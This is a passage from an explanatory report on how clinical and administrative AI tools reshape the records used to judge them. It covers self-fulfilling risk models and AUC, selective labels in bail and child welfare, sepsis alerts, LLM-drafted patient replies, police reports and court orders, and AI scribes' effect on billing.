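| Deaths | 90 | 110 |
| Share of survivors with the higher score | 70 ÷ 110 = 64% | 70 ÷ 90 = 78% |
| Share of deaths with the lower score | 60 ÷ 90 = 67% | 80 ÷ 110 = 73% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Although twenty more people die, the model looks better than before because its predictions have widened the gap between the two groups and made them easier to tell apart.

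Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it. A model can have a high AUC on old records and still be self-fulfilling. In their numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't need extreme conditions, but the experiments can't show how common it is in hospitals. It depends on a practice that doctors already follow. In small-cell lung cancer, for instance, they use prognostic scores to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

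### A useful alert that looks like a failure

The reverse can happen when doctors give extra treatment to high-risk patients. Suppose an alert flags 100 of 200 patients. Without extra care, 30 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would have a bad outcome, giving an AUC of about 0.66. Doctors treat the flagged patients, and only 10 of them now have a bad outcome. Because the two groups now have the same rate of bad outcomes, the AUC drops to 0.5, the same as guessing, although the alert has helped prevent 20 bad outcomes. If treatment worked even better and only 5 flagged patients had a bad outcome, the AUC would fall to about 0.41.

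Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how acting on a model's predictions changes its measured performance, using a real hospital model with an AUC of 0.86. They assumed that doctors treated some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that treatment prevented some of the bad outcomes. As they made treatment more frequent and more effective, the measured AUC fell as low as 0.24, although the model had not changed. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might have switched the model off.

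So a change in AUC means little unless one also knows whom doctors treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it means in a simple setting:

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
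| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row and the alert is in the bottom row. The table works because treatment changes for only one of the two groups. If the gap between them widens, either the group with the better outlook has improved or the other group has got worse, and we can tell which from the earlier treatment policy.

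This requires that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that the model separates patients into two groups. Hospitals rarely meet all three conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table only to look back at a model that a hospital adopted without a proper test.

### What good calibration before and after implies

A calibration error can show that outcomes have changed, but not why. The radiotherapy model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20 percent survive after the change. The successful alert predicts bad outcomes for 30 percent of the flagged patients, but only 10 percent have one. In these examples, the direction of the error shows whether patients did better or worse. In a real hospital, sicker patients or a new drug could cause the same error.

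Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed the outcome it predicts. In their setting, each group's outcomes follow a simple rule:

change in outcome = change in treatment × effect of treatment

If the same prediction fits a group before and after the model is introduced, the left side of the equation is zero. Then either doctors are treating that group as they did before, or the treatment they added or withdrew doesn't affect the outcome.

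Van Amsterdam and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. If the hospital had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with *slow-growing* tumors, survival would have stayed at 70 percent, the model would have remained calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects. Something similar may have happened with bail in Utah, where judges demanded cash less often when they had a risk score, and crime did not clearly change.

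The proof also depends on each group having its own score. A real model may give a 30 percent risk to many kinds of patient. If half of them do better once the model is in use and the other half do worse by the same amount, the average stays at 30 percent and the model still looks calibrated.

According to Van Amsterdam and colleagues, US and European drug regulators want developers to monitor medical AI after its release, but the monitoring these regulators describe focuses mainly on predictive performance.

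### Outcomes that nobody can see

Decisions also determine which outcomes can be recorded, a problem known as selective labels. In bail cases, for example, a court can record missed hearings only among the people its judges release.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same high score and 50 of them would miss court if released. (This example and the next are invented.) The judge notices things missing from the model's data and jails 40 defendants, including 30 of those 50. Of the 60 she releases, 20 miss court, or 33 percent. A model that predicted 50 percent was right about the whole group, but the records make its prediction look too high. If a developer retrains the model on these records, it will predict 33 percent. If a court then relies on the new figure to release all such defendants, half of them will miss court.

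If the judge had followed the score and jailed all 100, there would be no outcomes for this group. The model could then be badly wrong about them for years without anyone finding out.

Child removal raises a different problem, because the agency helps to produce the outcome. Suppose a model gives high scores to 100 families and low scores to another 100, but the scores are worthless: in each group, 10 families have problems that would lead to a removal if someone investigated. If the agency investigates half of each group, it will remove children from about 5 families in each, and the AUC will be 0.5. If it then uses the scores to investigate 70 high-scoring families and 30 low-scoring ones, it will remove children from about 7 and 3. The AUC will rise to about 0.61, and the scores will seem to predict danger.

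Allegheny County's developers avoided this problem by training their model only on reports that staff had investigated. In the example, the removal rate would then be 10 percent in both groups. But this brings back the problem from bail, because if screeners investigate only the most alarming low-scoring reports, low-scoring families will look more dangerous in the data than they are. The county's check against hospital injury records avoids both problems.

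Sepsis records have the same weakness. In their 2026 study of Epic's second model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a missed case. An alert could also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition and make the alert look correct.

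Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that sepsis was about as common after the new model was introduced as before, which is somewhat reassuring. However, all four health systems had already been using the first version's alerts, so the earlier records could contain the same distortion. The alerts could also have changed which patients received the diagnosis without changing the total.

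### Doctors' suspicions in the data

A model can also perform well by detecting what staff already suspect. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and drugs, and those orders enter the electronic record. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered at the University of Michigan. They used 77,582 hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The model had produced a new score every 20 minutes. For each patient, they took the highest score up to a cutoff time, then repeated the test with earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggested that a doctor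 suspected sepsis.

| Scores included in the test | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row is not a fair test of early warning, because in 85 percent of the sepsis cases a doctor had placed one of these orders before the patient met the definition. Before any such order, the model did no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion," according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

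Some of the drop comes from having less data when predicting earlier, rather than from copying doctors. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. So perhaps more than half of Epic's drop reflects the harder task. The test may also be a little harsh, because patients with neither sepsis nor any of these orders had a whole hospital stay to reach a high score, while patients with sepsis often had only a few hours.

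Prevented cases don't explain the low AUC that Michigan published in 2021, though Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that AUCs like it may be low because alerts prevented some of the cases they predicted. As Kamran and colleagues note, the 2021 study left out hospitalizations in which the model could have alerted staff, and its result was similar to their own.

The timing was no better in two county emergency departments in 2023, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis. Even a prediction made hours before onset may come too late. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met a definition of sepsis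 that many developers use to train their models.

Epic's second model depends much less on doctors' orders. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 at each of the four health systems. But the size of the drop can depend on which order marks the start of suspicion. Another 2026 study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found little or no drop when the cutoff was blood cultures and antibiotics. Under one definition of sepsis, though, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first lactate test.

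Staff behavior also becomes an input outside hospitals. Allegheny's hotline score uses a family's past contact with the agency, and the diagnosis codes in billing records depend partly on what insurers pay for.

### Retraining on altered records

Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining a model on recent data. If they retrain the alert that cut bad outcomes from 30 to 10 percent, the new version will rate the high-risk patients as no riskier than anyone else and stop flagging them. If doctors then stop the extra treatment, the rate of bad outcomes goes back to 30 percent. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) is an early mathematical analysis of this problem.

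Scotland's health service uses a model to score people's risk of an emergency hospital admission, and family doctors could already see the third version's scores when researchers developed the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* warns that those doctors may have acted on the scores. A frail patient who stayed out of hospital because a doctor acted on a high score would then appear in the new training data as having been at low risk.

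Retraining can also make a model's errors worse. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, warned that doctors who follow an imperfect model change the data used to train later models. For example, doctors sometimes treat patients whose lungs have failed with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It is scarce and risky, so a hospital might refuse it to anyone with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that gives a 9 percent chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops offering them ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on those deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0 percent. If ECMO improves in the meantime,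 the records won't show that these patients could now benefit.

Acting on a prediction can prevent a hospital from learning, even when the prediction is correct. Perhaps all of these patients would have died on ECMO too. In that case the model affected how they died but not the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* treats this possibility as a problem in its own right. The hospital can't tell whether ECMO would have saved any of them, because it has stopped collecting evidence of how such patients do on it.

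The figures of 9 and 0 percent are illustrative, and most of the evidence on retraining comes from simulations. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarizes a simulation that used intensive-care records to predict death and acute kidney injury. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. Accuracy fell severely after retraining, even when doctors used the model fairly little. One model could also distort the data for another. If doctors act on a model's predictions to prevent kidney injuries, they may also prevent some deaths, and a mortality model built later will learn from the altered death records.

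Not retraining a model also has drawbacks. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers six years of emergency visits, including the pandemic. The average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. No doctor acted on the simulated predictions, so the model caused none of the change in the data, and retraining works best under that condition. In a working hospital, both the model and outside events change the data, and staff can't tell from a drop in accuracy which is responsible.

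### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to hide the score for some randomly chosen patients and test the model on them, because their treatment should be roughly what it would have been without the model. Ansari and colleagues describe this as a randomized trial that never ends. They point out that it becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on the scores, since patients without a score may get worse care.

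A small group of patients with hidden scores also gives imprecise results. If a hospital hides the scores of 500 patients and 5 percent of them develop sepsis, the test includes only 25 cases. A measured AUC of 0.80 would then have a margin of error of about 0.1 in either direction. Hiding the score also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because a judge who can't see it will still jail some defendants, and no one can observe what they would have done if released.

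*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses an easier approach, which is to check the model only on patients whom doctors chose not to treat. Treatment can't have altered these patients' outcomes. But high-scoring patients whom doctors leave untreated may have looked well to them, which would make these patients unrepresentative of other high-scoring patients. Doctors will also leave fewer high-scoring patients untreated as they come to trust the model.

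Hospitals could also record what people did with each prediction. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid, who worked on the intensive-care simulation, recommends tracking every patient whom a model's predictions have affected. A useful log would show whether the score appeared, who saw it and what they did next. Developers could then give less weight to affected outcomes when they retrain the model, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. That would leave less data to learn from, and most of the lost data would come from the high-risk patients for whom doctors most need accurate predictions.

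Simply adding treatment as an input to the model can make its predictions worse. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the model may associate treatment with higher risk and raise the predicted risk of patients whom treatment has made safer.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds the prevented outcomes back in:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (outcomes prevented ÷ patients flagged)

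In the earlier example, 10 of 100 flagged patients have a bad outcome and treatment prevented another 20, so the true share is 10% + 20% = 30%. Knowing that treatment prevented 20 requires a trustworthy estimate of how well the treatment works for these patients. The correction performed well in the researchers' simulations, but the simulated doctors never based treatment on a sign of danger that the model couldn't see. Real doctors often do, which makes treatment effects hard to estimate from records.

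The most thorough remedy is to predict something different. Instead of one forecast for each patient, a model can give the expected outcome under each available treatment, an approach known as prediction under intervention. For the hospital with too much radiotherapy, it would produce these figures:

| | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
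| Slow-growing tumors | 70% | 70% |

The hospital would then see that it should stop treating slow-growing tumors, since stopping would cause no additional deaths. The predictions would also remain valid after the policy changed, because each one is made for a specified treatment.

Balcarcel and colleagues note that such models ideally need data from randomized trials, with detailed information about each patient. Developers can use ordinary records only if they include every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Even that would not be enough in the radiotherapy example, because the hospital had treated everyone and so had no records of untreated patients from which a model could have learned the 20 percent.

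## Language models that draft messages, case notes and police reports

A language model that drafts a letter or a case note writes part of an institution's records, while a risk score affects those records through what staff do about it. A caseworker who sees a score of 15 still has to decide what to say about the family, but a draft already sets the topic, order and wording.

Most of the field evidence comes from hospitals that use language models to draft replies to patients. Doctors can spend 50 minutes a day on messages from patients in online portals, more than a third of it outside working hours, according to research cited by Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. They studied a drafting tool from Epic at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. One language model sorted each message into a category, such as test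 results or medications. A second, GPT-4, wrote a draft from the message and selected facts in the patient's chart. The doctor saw the message and the draft together and could start from the draft or from a blank reply. Nobody could send a draft without opening it first.

### From writing to checking

*Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024) says that clinicians who use drafts from a language model move from being "Experts" to being "Judges". Judging a draft can take as much medical work as writing a reply. If the draft tells a patient that a scan was normal, the doctor still has to check the scan report.

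In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited a language model's drafts for others, and told the model what to change for the rest. Instructing the model took less effort than editing by hand, but it was less precise and introduced errors. The doctors mostly edited to fit generic answers to local practice and their patients' expectations, which the model had no access to. The drafts were mostly accurate, but the doctors sometimes left mistakes in, a sign of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily).

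### Longer replies in the same time

The first hospital studies, published in 2024, found no time savings. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) studied 122 physicians at the University of California San Diego. With drafts available, physicians spent 21.8 percent more time reading messages and their replies were 17.9 percent longer. The time they spent replying did not change significantly.

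At Stanford, 162 clinicians tried the drafts for five weeks in the summer of 2023. They used about 20 percent of the drafts and saved no time, but their average score for the burden of the work fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. The burden result is less solid than the timings, because fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys and there was no comparison group. Still, a draft can make a task less tiring without making it shorter, for instance by sparing a doctor from having to think of a first sentence.

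The Groningen study, which covered 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 2024, shows where the time went:

| | Blank reply | Reply that kept part of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

The doctors spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds before they started writing, presumably reading the draft. The stages don't add up to the totals, probably because the figures are medians. The difference in total time could easily be due to chance. Replies that started from a draft were about 60 percent longer, at 54 words compared with 34.

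Measures differ on how much of the drafts clinicians kept. Clinicians started from the draft in 58 percent of replies, but by one measure of word overlap, only 227 of those 529 replies kept even a tenth of it. By another measure, the remaining 302 shared 58 percent of their words with the draft, compared with 16 percent for replies that started blank, so the first measure probably understates the drafts' influence. Clinicians spent 100 seconds writing those 302 replies, longer than when they started blank, which suggests that a bad draft can slow them down.

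To comply with European rules on medical devices, the hospital had also instructed the model not to give medical advice. Many patients ask for such advice, so a less restricted tool might have done better.

### Ninety-six drafts that nobody sends

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They chose the AI draft 19.4 percent of the time. NYU Stern's *New Research Reveals Uptake of AI-powered Messaging in Healthcare Settings* gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, a saving of about 7 percent.

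But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 percent that never got a reply. If the 19.4 percent is a share of replies, then out of 100 messages, about 20 received a reply and about 4 of those replies started from a draft. At 24 seconds saved per reply, the total saving is roughly 96 seconds. The other 96 drafts went unused, and looking at each for one second would cancel the saving.

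The tool may not have caused even the 24-second difference. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, and they may have picked the simple messages, which would have been quicker to answer anyway.

Ratings of the drafts would not have predicted such low use. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 primary care physicians in the same health system rated replies by a language model and by health professionals as comparable in quality, and preferred the model's for empathy and communication style. This was close to a model-level evaluation, because the physicians were not working through their own inboxes. The model's replies were longer and harder to read, and the staff in the later study tended to choose short, informative drafts. Better instructions to the model raised use from 12 to 20 percent, mainly among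 physicians.

The pattern extends beyond these hospitals. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 of AI-drafted replies. Most used simulated or de-identified messages instead of a working inbox. In the live pilots, clinicians used few drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, though many felt less burdened.

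A longer reply may also prompt another message from the patient, because it contains more to ask about. At New York's speeds, one extra message for every 14 drafted replies would cancel out the time saved (331 ÷ 24 ≈ 14). A helpful reply could equally well prevent a follow-up question. Timing each reply separately doesn't show which happens.

### Faster with a draft, slower after the rollout

*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil 2026) summarizes a much larger study at Columbia University's medical center in New York. The study compared first replies from before and after the center introduced Epic's drafts in December 2024. It covered 983,154 replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. Turnaround time was 29.5 percent shorter when clinicians used a draft, but across all messages it rose by 8.6 percent after the rollout.

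Both figures can be correct. Assume that clinicians used drafts for 20 percent of replies, as at Stanford, and that turnaround averaged 100 minutes before the rollout. An 8.6 percent rise makes the new average 108.6 minutes. If replies with a draft took 29.5 percent less time than the others, they averaged about 81 minutes and the others about 115. Replies without a draft would then have become 15 percent slower.

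That could happen if clinicians answered the messages with usable drafts first and left the rest waiting. The tool would then have changed the order of the queue more than the speed of the work. The slowdown may instead have come from a rise in messages or a staff shortage at the center that winter. With only one site and about six months of data after the rollout, the study can't settle this. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, also reports that turnaround rose with adoption, although the headline is about faster replies.

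The share of replies sent after hours barely changed overall. Using a draft lowered that share by 3.67 percentage points for questions about test results that arrived during the day, but raised it by 4.52 points for messages that arrived outside clinic hours. Yesil attributes the increase to drafts making it easier to answer from home in the evening. The patient gets a quicker answer, and the doctor works more in the evening. The exact figures are uncertain because the results changed somewhat with the definition of working hours.

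*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes research by Poursoltan and colleagues on how physicians change these drafts. Messages that interpreted clinical information each took the longest to edit, but scheduling changes took the most time in total because they were so common. A hospital might therefore save more time by giving the model access to the clinic's calendar than by improving its medical knowledge.

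### What a 26 percent reduction in editing means

Researchers at Dartmouth College tried to estimate the editing work without watching anyone edit. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system. They had language models draft replies to a sample of messages and compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. Sentences in the draft with no counterpart in the clinician's reply count as deletions, and sentences missing from the draft count as additions:

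reduction in editing = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

The best models scored 25 to 26 percent on a formula that compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and then writing a reply. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) lists this as a 26 percent reduction in editing, but it doesn't mean a quarter less work, because the baseline includes deleting the draft.

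Suppose a doctor would have written a 7-sentence reply, and the model's draft has 15 sentences, 3 of which match hers. She deletes 12 and adds 4, which makes 16 edits. Deleting the whole draft and writing her own reply would take 15 + 7 = 22 edits, so the formula gives a reduction of 6 ÷ 22, or 27 percent. But with a blank page, she would only have had to write 7 sentences. The draft saves her from writing 3 of those, but she has to read 15 and delete 12. Deleting is quick, so she may still save time, but the score can't show whether she does. These proportions are close to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model tested. About a fifth of its draft content matched the clinician's reply.

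Some of the mismatch comes from differences in how doctors write, not from the quality of the drafts. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the reduction was only 24 percent. Even if a model wrote like a good doctor, its drafts would still look wrong to most of its users.

The health system does not allow these models to answer live messages, so no clinician in the analysis used the drafts to reply to a patient. The team plans to measure real editing time next (Kelly, 2026, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*).

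Newer models probably do write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts from two hospital-built systems, based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, higher than Epic's and expected them to need less editing. The biggest improvements were in completeness and empathy, with smaller ones in correctness. The test again used old messages, 51 in total. Both models are also well behind the best now available. Clinicians should use better drafts more often and rewrite them less. But they will still spend time reading drafts for messages that need no reply, and a doctor who has seen many good drafts may check the next one less carefully.

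### Advice that follows the draft

The Dartmouth measure assumes that a doctor edits until the reply matches what she would have written alone. Shan Chen and colleagues tested something close to that assumption in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024). Six cancer doctors answered simulated patient messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The median length was 34 words for the unaided replies, 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited replies. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies.

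Chen's experiment was small and used invented patients, and doctors may take more care with real ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes physicians who kept a draft's pleasantries but edited the substance. If Chen's result holds in clinics, it matters more than the seconds saved, because patients would receive different advice depending on whether the software was on. Chen's doctors judged that a few percent of the unedited drafts could have caused severe harm.

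Drafts differ from doctors' replies in one consistent way, which is that they answer when a doctor would ask. Seegmiller and colleagues counted what replies contained. The models in this comparison are three small open ones with no special instructions:

| Share of replies that include | Clinicians | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medication | 30% | 5% |
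| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A plan for treatment or tests | 19% | 82% |

Some of the clinicians were paid to write ideal replies without the usual time pressure, so they might have asked more questions than they would at work. But *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found the same weakness in primary care, where 52 of the 139 drafts of general replies it examined had shortcomings in how they gathered information. Patient Care Online gives an example from the Dartmouth research, in which a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux reported persistent nausea. The draft suggested changes to her diet, while her physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

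The advice about diet in that draft is reasonable, so a doctor reading it has to notice that a question is missing, which is harder than spotting a false statement. Special training raised the models' rate of questions about symptoms to 29 percent, so the gap can be narrowed. It isn't known how often doctors who start from a draft add the missing question, or whether omitting it delays patients' diagnoses.

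### Case notes, police reports and court orders

Outside medicine, the evidence is much thinner. No published study appears to have measured whether AI drafting changes which families an agency investigates, whom prosecutors charge or what judges decide. There is some evidence about time, errors and checking.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence on whether AI drafting saves police officers time. In this randomized trial of 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized US department, software that drafts reports from body-camera audio had no significant effect on how long officers took to write them. Officers often believe that such tools save time, and a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, said they saved him six to eight hours a week. One draft there stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had recorded *The Princess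 and the Frog* playing in the background. Any officer would catch that error, but a misheard name or a threat attributed to the wrong person is easier to miss.

The officer who was at the scene checks the draft and signs the report. This is sensible because nobody else knows what happened, but an officer who reads the draft before trying to recall the incident may come to remember it as the draft describes it. It would help to compare the draft with the signed version, as the Groningen researchers did with patients' messages. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported in 2025 that Draft One, the report-writing tool from the body-camera company Axon, did not keep the original draft. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft as long as the report.

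In the Utah trial described earlier, judges based their bail decisions partly on a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. If software writes that text, it could affect bail decisions more than the risk score does.

In Britain, social workers use AI tools that transcribe their conversations and turn them into case notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, interviewed some of these social workers for *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026). The interviewees valued the time saved, but some described serious mistakes, including a record that wrongly suggested a client had suicidal thoughts. Some checked the notes much more thoroughly than others. A mistake in the notes can last for years, because the next team to receive a report about the family will look up its history and may have no way to tell which sentences the software wrote.

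Courts have less excuse for weak checking, since a judge's staff normally review a draft order before the judge signs it. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as invented quotations. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that both orders had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers in the two cases had spotted the mistakes, which they could do because a false quotation can be looked up. A draft that quotes every case correctly but leaves out the losing side's best argument would be much harder to catch.

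## AI note-taking in clinics, billing codes and insurers' responses

In US clinics, the wording of a note can change the price of the visit it describes. An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, and a language model drafts a note from it for the clinician to check. Staff or software then translate the note into billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026.

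### How a fuller note raises the payment

Office visits have up to five billing levels, and higher levels pay more. Since 2021, the level has depended mainly on how complex the medical decisions were or how much time the clinician spent. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the payment difference between neighboring levels.

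Suppose a patient comes in about a sore knee, and the doctor also reviews her diabetes and renews her blood pressure prescription. If the doctor types the note that evening and mentions only the knee, the note may support a level 3 bill. A note from an AI scribe that captures the whole conversation may support level 4. The insurer pays more for the second note, though the doctor did the same work.

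Coding intensity is the share of visits billed at the better-paid levels. It can rise because patients are sicker, notes are more complete, or clinics bill for complexity that wasn't there.

### What clinicians billed after getting a scribe

The most detailed study of billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using a difference-in-differences design and records from January 2023 to April 2025. They measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), the points that Medicare assigns to each service and multiplies by a dollar rate. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week and had 0.80 more visits. At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32.35 per unit, that is worth $3,044 a year:

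1.81 units × 52 weeks × $32.35 ≈ $3,044

Only about half of the weekly gain of 1.81 RVUs seems to come from higher billing per visit. Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* quotes an editorial by two Stanford physicians that puts the gains at 5.8 percent more RVUs and 2.8 percent more visits. Those percentages imply that physicians started at about 31 RVUs and 29 visits a week, or 1.1 RVUs per visit, so the extra 0.80 visits would account for about 0.9 of the added RVUs. The rest fits the study's finding that each visit brought in 0.04 more RVUs, or about 4 percent.

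Physicians chose whether to adopt the scribe, and those who wanted to see more patients may have been more eager to try it. Adopters and non-adopters had followed parallel trends beforehand, which reduces this concern. Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or overbilling.

The share of claims that insurers denied did not change, but this doesn't show that the codes were right, because an insurer can pay a claim without checking whether the note supports the code. The editorialists therefore went too far in telling Medscape, on the basis of the steady denial rate, that scribes can raise income "without compromising billing integrity". The data also end six months before Cigna, a large insurer, began automatically lowering some of these codes.

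*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a larger study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, found a smaller gain. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five academic centers, of whom 1,809 adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on notes per eight hours of scheduled patient care and had 0.49 more visits a week. Their estimated revenue from visits rose by $167 a month (confidence interval $87 to $248), or about $2,000 a year.

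Half an extra visit a week is about 2.1 visits a month, so the $167 increase comes to roughly $79 per extra visit. Medicare pays about that much for an ordinary office visit, so the extra visits alone could explain the whole increase. This study therefore provides little evidence that clinicians billed more per visit, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule that out. It also isn't independent confirmation of the first study, because UCSF was one of the five centers and supplied 552 of the adopters.

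Studies disagree about whether AI scribes lead to more visits. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that 125 scribe users at the University of Chicago spent less time on notes but completed no more visits a month than similar clinicians. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* reported that RVUs at the Providence health system rose immediately without an increase in patients. Billing per visit must have risen there, because doctors either did more for each patient or coded the same care differently.

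Human scribes had a similar effect. *Effect of a National VHA Medical Scribe Pilot on Provider Productivity* reports a randomized pilot at the U.S. Veterans Health Administration. Cardiology clinics assigned human scribes recorded about 8 more visits and 25 more RVUs per full-time clinician than the comparison clinics. The agency pays its doctors salaries, so they had less reason to inflate codes than doctors whose income depends on billing. The result makes it more plausible that some of the increase with AI scribes comes from clinicians no longer writing the notes themselves.

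Software companies advertise much larger gains. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor claims $13,000 a year per clinician, more than four times the UCSF estimate and over six times the five-center one. The academic studies also involve financial interests, since health systems keep the extra revenue. Mass General Brigham, one of the five centers, had invested in Abridge, one of three companies whose scribes the centers used. Excluding that center's data did not weaken the results.

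### Six health systems with no comparison group

Trilliant Health, a market research company, examined insurance claims from six health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by about 14 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, 80 percent of new-patient visits were billed at these levels by 2024.

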